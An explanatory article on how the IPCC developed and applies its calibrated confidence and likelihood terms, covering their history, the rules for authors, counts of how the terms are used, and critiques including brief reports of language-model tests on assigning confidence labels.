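# The IPCC's calibrated uncertainty language: confidence levels and the likelihood scale

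## What the IPCC's uncertainty terms are and how they developed

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. Three Working Groups write its assessment reports, which are published every five to eight years. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers the impacts of climate change and how to adapt to them, and Working Group III covers mitigation, or ways to limit climate change. This division dates from the First Assessment Report of 1990, according to *Framing, Context and Methods* (Chen, Rojas and colleagues). Each chapter is written by researchers who together assess the published literature on its subject. The physical science volume of 2001 had 122 lead authors, 515 contributing authors and 337 expert reviewers, according to its *Summary for Policymakers* (Albritton, Allen and colleagues,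 2001). Delegations from 99 governments then approved that summary in Shanghai.

Because so many people wrote the IPCC's reports, the words they used for uncertainty were inconsistent. The IPCC's (2000) guidance for its Third Assessment Report lists some of the terms used until then, including "almost certain", "probable", "likely", "possible" and "doubtful". Nobody had defined these terms, so "probable" could mean different things in different chapters, and the public and the media interpreted the terms in their own ways. Researchers who model the costs and benefits of climate policy need probabilities as inputs, so when climate scientists supplied only a word, the modellers had to make up the number themselves.

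The IPCC now uses two sets of defined terms. *Confidence* terms express an author team's judgement of how valid a finding is, given the evidence for it and the agreement among experts. There are five levels, from "very low" to "very high". *Likelihood* terms express the probability that an event or outcome has occurred or will occur, from "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1%) to "virtually certain" (above 99%).

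The IPCC calls this vocabulary "calibrated" because the meaning of each term is fixed in advance. The word is slightly unfortunate, because in the study of forecasting a person is calibrated if their stated probabilities match what happens. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days for which they give a 70% chance of rain. The 2000 guidance uses both senses. It criticizes uncalibrated terms, and a few pages later it describes weather forecasters, bookmakers and tournament bridge players as making well-calibrated forecasts of events that recur. IPCC terms are calibrated in the first sense by definition, but defining "likely" as a probability above 66% does not show that two thirds or more of the outcomes called likely occur.

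### The terms at work: human-caused warming

The terms are best known from a series of statements on whether people are warming the climate. In 1995, before the IPCC had a common scale, the Second Assessment Report concluded that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Six years later, Albritton and colleagues judged that "most of the observed warming over the last 50 years" was likely due to the increase in greenhouse gas concentrations, where "likely" meant a 66–90% chance.

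In 2007 the term became "very likely", or more than 90%. *Treatment of uncertainties in IPCC Assessment Reports* (Mastrandrea and Mach, 2011) quotes in full the Fourth Report's claim that most of the rise in global average temperatures since the mid-20th century was very likely due to the observed increase in greenhouse gases from human activity. Working Group I's summary for the Fifth Report (2013) said human influence was "extremely likely", meaning at least 95%, to have been the dominant cause of the warming since the mid-20th century. In 2021, *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) used no term from the likelihood scale: "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land."

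The claim changed across these reports, so the sequence as a whole does not show a single claim becoming more certain. In 1995 the IPCC said only that a human influence was discernible. In 2001 and 2007 it specified a quantity (most of the warming) and a cause (greenhouse gases), and in 2013 it widened the cause to human influence as a whole, which includes the cooling effect of air pollution. In 2021 it called it "unequivocal" that people have warmed the climate, without specifying by how much in that statement. Allan and colleagues give the amount separately, as a *likely* range of 0.8–1.3°C for the human-caused rise in global surface temperature between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019. Their best estimate is 1.07°C, and the observed rise was 1.06°C.

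"Unequivocal" is also not the highest term on the likelihood scale. Allan and colleagues allow authors to state a key finding as fact, without a calibrated term. Chen and colleagues point out that an IPCC report had first called the warming itself unequivocal, whatever its cause, in 2007.

### The 2000 paper and the Third Report

Before 2000, a few Working Group I chapters in the First Assessment Report and most Working Group II chapters in the Second labelled findings with levels of confidence, but without numbers. The first guidance for all three Working Groups was a 2000 IPCC paper by Richard Moss and the climatologist Stephen Schneider. They treated probability as a degree of belief, meaning how strongly the lead authors and reviewers believe an event will occur, given the available observations, model results and theory. Some scientists objected that only long records, repeatable trials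 or many model runs can justify a probability. Moss and Schneider replied that even laboratories cannot run an unlimited series of identical trials, and that policymakers need expert judgement based on what is known at the time. They did require authors to state which kind of probability they were using.

The confidence scale in the paper was numerical and covered the whole range from 0 to 1:

- very high confidence: 95% or more
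- high confidence: 67–95%
- medium confidence: 33–67%
- low confidence: 5–33%
- very low confidence: 5% or less

Some reviewers of the drafts disliked having only one option, so Moss and Schneider added four terms for the state of knowledge, which authors could use to explain a confidence level but not to replace it. "Well established" meant much evidence and high agreement. "Established but incomplete" meant high agreement but less evidence, "competing explanations" meant much evidence but low agreement, and "speculative" meant little evidence and low agreement.

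They also recommended a sequence of steps for each major finding. An author team should first identify the most important factors and uncertainties, including anything it treats as given, and then document the ranges in the literature. Next it should decide how much precision the science supports, which may be no more than "increase" or "decrease". It should then describe the distribution of possible values, starting with the end points and any outliers, then the shape, and finally a best estimate. The best estimate comes last because people who start with one tend to anchor on it and draw the range too narrowly. The team then rates the state of knowledge in the calibrated terms and writes a "traceable account" explaining how it reached its estimate. Finally, the team could bring in outside specialists to elicit probabilities from the experts by formal methods.

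Much of the advice concerned misuse of the scale. Someone who knows almost nothing about El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, could attach medium confidence to the statement that global warming could increase its frequency, because an increase and a decrease would look equally probable. The label would be correct but uninformative. Moss and Schneider wanted a bounded claim instead, such as that more than two degrees of warming would cause a substantial increase (a claim in which they themselves had low confidence). They also warned against merging rival schools of thought into one average. In a survey of 16 climate scientists on how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, one respondent's estimate differed radically from the other 15, and a combined distribution would have hidden the split.

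The Third Report followed this guidance unevenly. According to Mastrandrea and Mach, Working Group II followed the paper closely, Working Group III used no calibrated language, and Working Group I created its own scale, the first version of the likelihood scale. Its seven terms covered adjoining ranges that did not overlap, so "likely" meant 66–90% and "very likely" meant 90–99%. Critics said the report handled uncertainty poorly in the conclusions that mattered most for policy.

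Readers of the whole report also had to distinguish between two numerical scales. The notes to one Third Report table, which the website GreenFacts reproduces, define "likely" as a 66–90% chance and "high confidence" as a probability of 67–95%. The definitions did not make clear how the scales differed, because Albritton and colleagues introduced the likelihood terms as "judgmental estimates of confidence".

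### The 2005 note

The IPCC held a workshop to gather past experience for the Fourth Report's authors (IPCC 2004), then issued a four-page guidance note that included both scales (IPCC 2005). Authors were to use confidence to express how far they trusted a model, an analysis or a statement to be correct, and likelihood to express the probability of a well-defined outcome.

The first of three tables of terms was a grid for describing the state of understanding, with the amount of evidence ("limited" to "much") on one axis and the level of agreement ("low" to "high") on the other. It replaced the four terms of 2000, and authors were to use it alone where they had no basis for numbers. If a finding reached "high agreement, much evidence", they could go on to the other two tables.

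The second table kept the five levels of confidence but replaced the bands with rough odds. "Very high confidence" meant at least 9 chances out of 10 of being correct, "high" about 8, "medium" about 5, "low" about 2 and "very low" less than 1. The note reserved the bottom two levels for matters of major concern.

The third table held the likelihood scale, taken over from Working Group I with one important alteration:

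| Term | Working Group I, 2001 | 2005 note |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | above 99% | above 99% |
| Very likely | 90–99% | above 90% |
| Likely | 66–90% | above 66% |
| Medium likelihood (2001), about as likely as not (2005) | 33–66% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% | below 33% |
| Very unlikely | 1–10% | below 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | below 1% | below 1% |

By 2005 the bands had become open-ended. An outcome with a probability of 95% counted only as "very likely" on the 2001 scale, but as both "likely" and "very likely" on the 2005 scale. Authors who were sure of the lower bound but not the upper could now call an outcome "likely" without denying that it might be "very likely". However, readers could infer only a minimum probability from "likely". The IPCC note also described the boundaries as "fuzzy", so 66% was never meant as a sharp line.

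The other change made confidence harder to tell from likelihood. "High confidence" now stood for about 80%, which was well within the range of "likely". The two terms were supposed to describe different things, and they do when confidence applies to a model, since one can have high confidence in a model that puts the chance of drought at 30%. But for the statement that droughts will increase, they measure the same thing, because the chance that the statement is correct is the chance that droughts will increase. Mastrandrea and Mach found this overlap in Working Group II's 2007 summary, which used "likely" in one sentence for the conclusion that human-caused warming had had a discernible influence on many physical and biological systems, and "high confidence" in another for nearly the same conclusion.

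Authors also disagreed about what a likelihood term should take into account. Suppose the models point to a very likely outcome, but the authors suspect that the models leave out an important process. They could report "very likely" and state their doubt about the models separately, as a level of confidence, or they could allow for the doubt by lowering the likelihood to "likely". The 2005 note left both options open. Working Group I's chapter on the causes of warming lowered its likelihoods to allow for uncertainties missing from the studies, without specifying by how much. The famous "very likely" of 2007 was therefore an expert judgement that went beyond the statistical results.

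### The InterAcademy Council review and the 2010 note

In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed how the IPCC works. It criticised some authors for reporting high confidence in statements with little evidence behind them, and others for making statements so vague that they were hard to refute, which made it safe to assign them high confidence.

The Council made six recommendations about uncertainty, which the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* lists with the IPCC's replies. The Council wanted every Working Group to use the evidence and agreement terms, which only Working Group III had relied on in 2007, and chapter authors to provide traceable accounts of their ratings. It said authors should give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and should state the basis for them. It also said they should stop using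 the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. Finally, it recommended that they print the likelihood scale in numbers as well as words and, where practical, use formal methods to elicit expert judgements.

The IPCC was already revising its guidance when the Council published its review on 30 August. The Working Group co-chairs had met near Stanford on 6 and 7 July. The revision produced the IPCC's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2010), which was meant to give all three Working Groups one approach for the Fifth Report. It kept the five levels of confidence but removed their numbers. The IPCC says it did this so that people would not read a level of confidence as a subjective probability. Likelihood became the only scale with probabilities attached, and authors were to use it after judging evidence, agreement and confidence.

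Another argument for the change is that the old numerical scale left authors no way to use "low confidence" for what most people would take it to mean, that little is known either way. If "low confidence" means 2 chances out of 10 that a statement is correct, then the opposite statement has 8 chances out of 10, which is high confidence. Without numbers, the term can mean that little is known. Mastrandrea and Mach also expected confidence to suit findings about human choices, for which Working Group III had considered numerical scales unworkable.

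The 2010 change also had a drawback, because readers can no longer check their interpretation of "high confidence" against a number. Moss and Schneider had insisted on numbers in 2000 because experiments showed that people interpret the same uncertainty words very differently, a finding that applies to "high confidence" as much as to "probable".

The IPCC wrote the 2010 note for the Fifth Report and kept it for the Sixth, where Allan and colleagues describe their terms as consistent with the Fifth. A diagram in the IPCC's *Back chapter figures* sets out the procedure for authors and gives the 2010 note as its source. Janzwood observes in *Confident, likely, or both* that the framework stayed unchanged despite criticism that authors had applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions among its scales remained unclear. IPCC workshop papers from February 2026 still cite the 2010 note.

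The IPCC does not seem to have published a new note for the Seventh Report, although it appointed 664 authors from more than 100 countries in August 2025 (IPCC, 2026). It scheduled the expert review of Working Group I's first draft for 10 August to 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026).

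## How authors assign a confidence level and a likelihood

IPCC authors still choose their terms by the procedure in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Each author team applies it to its key findings, which are the conclusions in the executive summary of its chapter. For each finding, the team rates the evidence and the agreement among scientists, then decides whether it can state a level of confidence, and finally whether it can express the uncertainty as a probability. Most published findings carry either a level of confidence or a measure of probability. If the team can give neither, it reports its ratings of evidence and agreement.

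The ratings apply to an exact claim, so its wording matters. Mastrandrea and colleagues want findings that are general enough to reflect the evidence but not so general that they lose substance. They also tell authors to separate causes from effects. A team may be very sure that a metre of sea level rise would flood a certain delta and much less sure that the sea will rise by a metre. It should rate the two claims separately, because in a single rating, doubts about the cause would obscure a severe consequence.

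### Evidence and agreement

Evidence includes observations, experiments, theory, model results, an understanding of the mechanism and expert judgement. The team considers its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rates it overall as "limited", "medium" or "robust". Agreement is the degree of consensus on the finding across the scientific community, not just within the team. The team rates it "low", "medium" or "high".

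Agreement can be low even when the evidence is consistent. If the only three surveys of a coral reef all find that it is shrinking, but all used the same unreliable method, reef scientists have good reason to doubt the conclusion, so agreement may be low. Agreement can also be high when there is little direct evidence, for example when few people have measured an effect but it follows from well-established physics.

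Three ratings for evidence and three for agreement make nine combinations. What the team may report depends on the combination:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No rule | No rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |
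| **Low agreement** | Evidence and agreement terms only | No rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |

The written rules don't cover three of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement, including medium evidence with medium agreement. The Working Group co-chairs later advised authors to give a level of confidence for these combinations too whenever they could.

The author team has to explain all its ratings in a traceable account in the chapter. The account covers the evidence and the range of scientific views, and it may include the standards the team applied, how it reconciled conflicting results and the assumptions it made. The executive summary refers to the section that contains the account, so readers can check the reasons for a rating.

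### The level of confidence

Confidence generally rises with evidence and agreement, but no formula converts the two ratings into a confidence level, so two findings with "medium evidence, high agreement" can receive different levels. This flexibility makes sense because the summary terms omit detail. "Medium evidence" could describe two excellent studies or thirty mediocre ones, and a team might reasonably trust the two excellent studies more. However, readers cannot work out the confidence level from the ratings, or the ratings from the level, without the traceable account.

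Confidence in this sense also differs from "statistical confidence". Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval using a method whose intervals would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. When an author team assigns "high confidence", it also considers matters outside that calculation, such as whether the researchers measured the right thing.

As in 2005, authors should reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for matters of major concern, and carefully explain why they present such findings. Climate research contains many weakly supported claims, and listing them all would obscure the findings that governments need. Sometimes, though, the weak state of knowledge is itself important. If an ice sheet might collapse quickly and scientists understand the process poorly, coastal planners need to know both things. Because this rule filters the published findings, the small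 number with low confidence is a poor measure of how much of climate science is uncertain.

### Likelihood

After settling on a confidence level, the team considers whether the evidence supports a probability. The probability may come from a statistical analysis of observations, from model runs or from a formal survey of expert views. The team should normally have high or very high confidence before giving a probability. In its reply to the InterAcademy Council, the IPCC explained that these levels indicate enough evidence and agreement to support one.

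If the team knows the probability more precisely, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that it give the numbers, such as 90–95%, or the full distribution. Otherwise, the team uses the likelihood scale, which has seven standard terms and three additional ones (marked with asterisks below). Authors used the additional terms occasionally in the Fourth Report and may still use them when appropriate.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
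|---|---|
| Virtually certain | at least 99% |
| Extremely likely* | at least 95% |
| Very likely | at least 90% |
| Likely | at least 66% |
| More likely than not* | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | at most 33% |
| Very unlikely | at most 10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | at most 5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |

As on the 2005 scale, the boundaries are fuzzy and most of the ranges are nested, so an outcome with a 99% probability is also "likely". Authors should choose the language that conveys the most information, so "likely" usually suggests that the team was unwilling to write "very likely".

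The team should use "about as likely as not" when it has grounds to place an outcome's probability near the middle, not when it has no idea what the probability is. A tossed coin is about as likely as not to land heads, and people can say so because they know how coins behave. If nobody knows whether rainfall in a region will rise or fall, the team should report its ratings of evidence and agreement instead. This rule prevents the problem that Moss and Schneider warned about in their El Niño example, where ignorance could be mistaken for a medium rating.

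When a likelihood appears without a level of confidence, readers should assume that the team's confidence was high or very high. "Very likely" on its own therefore means both that the probability is at least 90% and that the basis for this number is sound. If the team gives a probability despite having less confidence in the basis, it should also state the level of confidence. Pairing a likelihood with a lower level of confidence later caused disputes.

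Authors can state a finding as fact when the evidence and understanding are overwhelming, as Working Group I did for human influence in 2021. There is no numerical threshold for this. It works only if authors label their other findings carefully, because readers cannot tell an established fact from a finding that someone forgot to label.

### Six common cases

Mastrandrea and colleagues list six situations, lettered A to F, that authors often face when they write about a variable (something scientists measure, simulate or calculate). The examples in this table are hypothetical and all concern future rainfall in one region.

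| Case | What the team knows | Example | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The variable is ambiguous, or the processes behind it are poorly known or hard to measure | Rainfall could rise or fall | Evidence and agreement terms, with no level of confidence |
| B | The direction of change, but not its size | Rainfall will fall | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement terms |
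| C | The order of magnitude | It will fall by tens of millimetres a year, not hundreds | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement terms |
| D | A range | It will fall by 20–60 mm | Likelihood or probability of the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| E | The probability of an event or a range of outcomes | There is a 90% chance that it will fall by at least 20 mm | Likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high |
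| F | A full probability distribution | Every possible change has a probability | A graph or percentiles, for which confidence should be high or very high |

The team should give readers some explanation in each case. In case A it should describe the conditions under which the variable would rise or fall, and in case B how far it can rule out a change in the opposite direction. If an estimate in case C depends heavily on one assumption, the team should rate its confidence in that assumption too. In cases D to F it should also estimate the role of structural uncertainty, the possibility that the models or theories are incomplete or wrong. In cases E and F it should try to describe the tails of the distribution, meaning the improbable values at either end, because an unlikely outcome can still do great damage.

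Authors may need to assess different parts of a variable's range separately. In 2007, Working Group I judged that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, was likely to be between 2°C and 4.5°C and very unlikely to be below 1.5°C. It could not rule out values above 4.5°C, but it gave no probability for them because it could not quantify one. A single range with one likelihood term would have implied that the upper end was as well understood as the lower.

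The cases run from least to most precise, and the IPCC's 2005 guidance treated its version of the list as a hierarchy. The 2010 group dropped the hierarchy because the kind of evidence varies by discipline. Research on how farmers adapt to drought may never yield a probability distribution, but its findings can still be well supported.

### Expert judgement: a range of future warming

Even a likelihood for a precise numerical range can depend on judgement at the last step. For example, in the Fourth Report, written under the 2005 note, Working Group I's chapter on global projections estimated how much warmer the world would be in 2090–2099 than in 1980–1999 under each of six emissions scenarios.

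The authors had several sets of results. Modelling groups around the world had run their full climate models in a coordinated set of experiments. Other researchers had varied the physics within individual models, used simpler models that run faster, or added the carbon cycle, the exchange of carbon between the air, land and oceans. Researchers had also tuned a simple model to match the full ones. For each approach, the authors could calculate an estimate or a range with established mathematical and statistical methods.

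The sets of results differed in kind, quality and origin, and there was no formal procedure for merging them. The authors therefore weighed them against one another and judged that warming was likely to fall between 40% below and 60% above the average of the full models. In the A2 scenario, which assumes a growing population and high emissions, that average was 3.4°C, so the likely range was 2.0–5.4°C.

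The range extends further upwards because, as the climate warms, the land and oceans take up a smaller share of the carbon dioxide that people emit. More of it then stays in the air and adds to the warming. The models with a carbon cycle included this effect, and the authors widened the upper side of the range to allow for it.

Even if emissions followed A2, "likely" left a chance of up to about a third that the warming would fall outside these limits, and the range did not show how that chance was divided between warming above 5.4°C and warming below 2.0°C. The authors also gave no probability that emissions would follow A2. Under the 2010 note, this would be a case D finding, and the authors could give the likelihood alone only if they had high confidence in the range. They would still have to combine the results by judgement.

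Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stay anchored to earlier ones, such as the range in the previous report. They suggest that each member of an author team write down their own assessment of the uncertainty before the discussion starts. Otherwise the group may overlook important views and settle on a range that is too narrow. If members change their minds during the discussion, the team should notice and allow time to review the changes. It should also agree on a balanced way to handle differing views before any dispute arises.

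These are suggestions, and teams do not have to publish the individual assessments, so a reader who sees "likely" may not be able to tell whether the members agreed from the start or started with very different views.

### What counts as robust evidence

Mastrandrea and colleagues write that evidence is generally most robust when there are several consistent and independent lines of high-quality evidence, but their note doesn't specify how many lines are needed or what makes the quality high. Two careful teams could therefore follow the rules and still rate the same studies differently. Readers could learn why from the teams' traceable accounts, but they would have no common standard for deciding which team was right.

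In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) also argue that the framework is hard to apply and that confidence statements often come from expert judgement instead of a transparent process that others could repeat. Their co-authors include Michael Mastrandrea, the first author of the 2010 note. They propose basing the ratings on systematic reviews, in which researchers define a question, search the literature for every relevant study, select studies by stated criteria, appraise their quality and combine the results by a documented method. Where no such review exists, Miersch and colleagues offer intermediate steps.

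The amount of literature strengthens their case. According to the background paper for the IPCC's *Workshop on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems, Workshop on Methods of Assessment* (2026), about as many new climate studies appear each year as the first four assessments covered in total. No author team can read all of the evidence to judge its amount and consistency. Members of the steering committee wrote the background paper, and the IPCC has not endorsed it.

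Medicine already has a more explicit system, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations). Reviewers usually start with a high rating for randomised trials and a low one for observational studies, and end with one of four levels of certainty. They can lower the rating for five reasons, which would apply as follows to the claim that carbon taxes reduce emissions:

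- risk of bias: the studies compared places with a tax to places that differed in other ways
- inconsistency: some studies found large reductions and others found none
- indirectness: the studies covered only rich countries, but the claim is about the whole world
- imprecision: there were so few data that the margins of error were wide
- publication bias: researchers who found no effect did not publish

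Miersch and Minx, in *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, had earlier tested a version of this approach with IPCC authors. The IPCC authors would define a specific question, summarise the evidence in a structured form, rate its certainty in the IPCC's terms and document how they did so.

GRADE makes a rating easier to check because reviewers have to give a reason for each reduction, though they still judge whether a problem is serious enough to count. It has no separate rating for agreement among scientists, and its starting points suit medicine better than climate research, where randomised trials are often impossible. GRADE fits best where many studies have asked the same question, such as what effects a tax has. It fits less well for questions such as the future of an ice sheet, where much of the evidence consists of theory, models and traces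 of past climates. Miersch and colleagues limit their proposal to quantitative studies of policies already in force, which matter to Working Groups II and III. Author teams therefore still decide what "robust" means for most of the physical science.

The workshop paper also lists assigning confidence and likelihood ratings among the things AI cannot do, because they require human judgement and knowledge that experts may not yet have published. Tests of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have had mixed results. In *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?* (Lu, 2025), the best model given the evidence text from the Sixth Report matched the authors' level of confidence 66% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "high". Without the evidence text, the best model in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth,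 2025) scored 48.7%, little more than the 47% in the same researchers' *ClimateX* (2023). Web search raised the score to 89.3%, but the models may simply have found the IPCC's published labels. Much stronger models have appeared since. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic trial in late 2025, in which 13 climate scientists revised an AI-drafted report on the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents. They kept most of the draft's content but lowered the confidence level from medium to low for the claim that people had caused the circulation to weaken.

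## How the terms have been used in the reports

The guidance gives author teams considerable freedom, so several researchers have counted which terms the teams choose. In 2017 Katharine Mach and colleagues compared the Summaries for Policymakers and chapter executive summaries of the Fourth and Fifth Assessment Reports. They found that calibrated terms had become more frequent, that all three Working Groups had moved towards confidence terms, and that statements of low certainty had become rarer in the Summaries for Policymakers.

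Janzwood extended the count to three special reports, which are shorter IPCC assessments of a single subject. They covered global warming of 1.5°C (2018), land (2019), and the ocean and frozen regions (2019). The Fourth Report's Summaries for Policymakers averaged 4.3 terms a page, while the land and ocean summaries had about 11. Confidence terms made up 79.4% of the terms in the 1.5°C summary, 93.6% in the land summary and 98.5% in the ocean summary. Ratings of evidence and agreement were still common in the chapters but had almost disappeared from the summaries.

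A growing share of the findings that policymakers read are stated with confidence terms, which have had no numerical meaning since 2010, and so come without a probability. The special reports probably make this trend look stronger than it is, because more of their lead authors had worked for Working Group II than for either of the other groups, and Working Group II has long preferred confidence terms. In the 1.5°C report, one chapter had 42% of the report's authors from Working Group I and 71% of its likelihood terms.

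### What happens to uncertain findings

In the special reports, terms of low certainty were fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries. IPCC authors told Janzwood that space was short and that governments, which approve the summaries line by line, wanted firm findings. One author imagined them objecting, "Tell us the things you know, not the things you don't know." *How Robust is the Evidence on Climate Security* (Scartozzi, 2022) found a similar shortage of low-confidence findings in Working Group II's writing on climate and security. For the Sixth Report, Lacombe and colleagues collected 8,094 sentences that ended with a confidence level in brackets, and almost none used "very low confidence".

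The rule that reserves low confidence for matters of major concern partly explains this. But the rule applies to both chapters and summaries, so it cannot explain why terms used in the chapters are missing from the summaries.

In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) counted 3,191 terms in the physical science volume of the Fifth Assessment Report, 1,979 for confidence and 1,212 for likelihood. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were low to medium, and 58% of the likelihood terms were just "likely" or "unlikely". The average level was much the same in the summaries as in the chapters.

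Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone remarkably conservative, given how widely scientists agree that people are warming the climate. They blame the IPCC's own rules, the complexity of the subject, and "seepage", their term for the pressure on scientists to write cautiously because of attacks from climate contrarians. The Fifth Report illustrates this complexity. It stated as fact that the climate system had taken up energy, but rated confidence in each contributing factor separately, from very high for carbon dioxide to low for the effect of airborne particles on clouds.

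The counts are weak evidence that the authors were too cautious. They leave out facts stated without a label. Authors also choose how wide to make a range, so the same knowledge could support a narrow range called "likely" or a wider one called "very likely". The counts also cannot distinguish seepage from accuracy, since authors under no pressure who reported exactly what they knew might have used the same terms.

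### Should the Working Groups differ?

The Working Groups have handled uncertainty differently since the Third Report. *Agreeing to disagree* (Swart, Bernstein and colleagues, 2009) argues that the groups have good reason to differ, because they assess different kinds of knowledge. Working Group I can draw on long, worldwide series of measurements. Working Group II has shorter and patchier records, and needs many assumptions to link a change in an ecosystem to the climate. Working Group III studies people, who act with goals in mind. A probability that emissions will be high in 2100 would depend on decisions that the governments reading the report have not yet made.

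The vocabulary of the Third Report fits this account. "Risk" appeared more than four times as often in Working Group II's volume as in Working Group III's, while "choice" appeared almost three times as often in Working Group III's. Some social scientists consider the calibrated terms irrelevant. One expert surveyed for *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?"

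Ha-Duong (2012), by one of Swart's co-authors, later argued that vague and incomplete knowledge affects all sciences, including those that study nature, and that the IPCC's guidance usefully gives them a single approach. Swart and colleagues describe an episode that supports this. In the Third Report, Working Group I's authors used observations and models to estimate a chance of more than 90% that human influence on the climate was detectable. They then lowered the term to "likely" because they had doubts about the models, but did not tell readers. The result looked like a measurement, although it included the same kind of judgement that Working Group II would have expressed as a level of confidence.

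The working groups also use each other's findings. In 2001, Working Group II had to reprint Working Group I's likelihoods for extreme weather in a volume that otherwise used confidence levels. Mach and colleagues attribute some of the variation to "somewhat arbitrary working-group and disciplinary preferences", which justify it less well than the nature of the evidence does.

Swart and colleagues are persuasive about which scale a group should choose, since a made-up probability for a school of economics helps nobody. Their argument does not justify giving the same term different meanings. The 2010 note in effect accepts this distinction by offering every group the same scales and letting each use those that suit its evidence. The note is less clear about what happens when authors use two scales at once.

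### A confidence level attached to a likelihood

The Fifth Report found that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere, and added "medium confidence". Janzwood draws on the philosopher Wüthrich to distinguish two readings of such a sentence. On the first, both scales measure how strongly the authors believe the finding, and they use likelihood when they have numbers and confidence when they don't, so the sentence rates the same belief twice. On the second, the likelihood is a result from particular data or models, and the confidence level is how much the authors trust that result. The second reading is closer to the 2010 note, under which a likelihood given without a confidence level presupposes high confidence.

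The best-known example concerns equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If S is this warming in °C and P is probability, the Fifth Report's three findings were:

- P(S between 1.5 and 4.5) ≥ 0.66, or "likely", with high confidence
- P(S below 1) ≤ 0.05, or "extremely unlikely", with high confidence
- P(S above 6) ≤ 0.10, or "very unlikely", with medium confidence

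The numbers are compatible. Distribution A in this invented example satisfies all three findings, while distribution B satisfies only the two with high confidence:

| Climate sensitivity | Distribution A | Distribution B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1°C | 2% | 1% |
| 1–1.5°C | 8% | 4% |
| 1.5–4.5°C | 75% | 70% |
| 4.5–6°C | 10% | 5% |
| Above 6°C | 5% | 20% |

If the authors published only distribution A, readers would see a 2% chance of a sensitivity below 1°C and a 5% chance of one above 6°C, but they would not know that the authors trusted the 2% more than the 5%. Changing the numbers would not help. Raising 5% to 10% would mean that a very high sensitivity was more probable, when the authors meant that the estimate was less reliable.

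The confidence levels also seem to conflict. The report assigns high confidence to the finding that at least 66% of the probability lies between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. This implies that the chance of more than 6°C is at most 34%, yet the report assigns only medium confidence to its own statement about sensitivities above 6°C. If a confidence level applies to an outcome, such as "more than 6°C", that outcome cannot have both high and medium confidence.

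### Nested sets of probabilities

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, treat confidence as a measure of how strong the grounds for a probability are, and illustrate this with two coins. Nobody has tossed the first, and the second has landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses. Someone forced to name a probability of heads might say one half for both, but would have far better grounds for the second answer.

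In 2018 the same three researchers proposed a way to build this into the IPCC's system. Each confidence level would apply to a whole probability statement, such as "the chance of more than 6°C is at most 10%", and would correspond to a set of probability distributions. For climate sensitivity, the high-confidence set contains every distribution that satisfies the first two findings, including A and B. The medium-confidence set contains only those that also satisfy the third, which include A but not B.

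The two findings are then consistent. The report assigns high confidence to the statement that the chance of more than 6°C is at most 34%, and only medium confidence to the statement that it is at most 10%, because a more precise statement is less certain.

The difference can change a decision. Suppose a flood barrier costs $15 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million that occurs only if climate sensitivity is above 6°C. A cautious government might compare the barrier's price with the worst expected loss without it. With the medium-confidence set, that loss is 10% of $100 million, or $10 million, so the barrier is not worth building. With the high-confidence set, it is $34 million, so the barrier is worth building. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill favour decision rules developed by Hill, in which higher stakes call for more confidence and therefore a larger set.

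Averaging the distributions, each weighted by the confidence it deserves, would be simpler, but it would still produce a single distribution, and the weights would again express confidence as numbers.

Nested sets also have drawbacks. Authors would have to judge the evidence for each probability statement, rather than settling on a confidence level first, and check that all their statements about a quantity are consistent. They could also raise their confidence just by widening a range. A probability "between 0 and 100%", for example, would deserve very high confidence but be useless. The biggest limitation is that the model applies only to findings that have a likelihood, which Janzwood's counts suggest are a small minority in recent summaries.

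Mach and colleagues, by contrast, had recommended replacing confidence with five levels of scientific understanding, and preferably reporting a likelihood without any second label. The history of climate sensitivity is an argument against leaving the label out. The IPCC gave a range of 1.5–4.5°C in 1990 and again in 2013, after more than two decades of further research. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the 1990 range had no defined likelihood. Readers who see only the range, or only the word "likely", cannot tell how much the evidence has improved.

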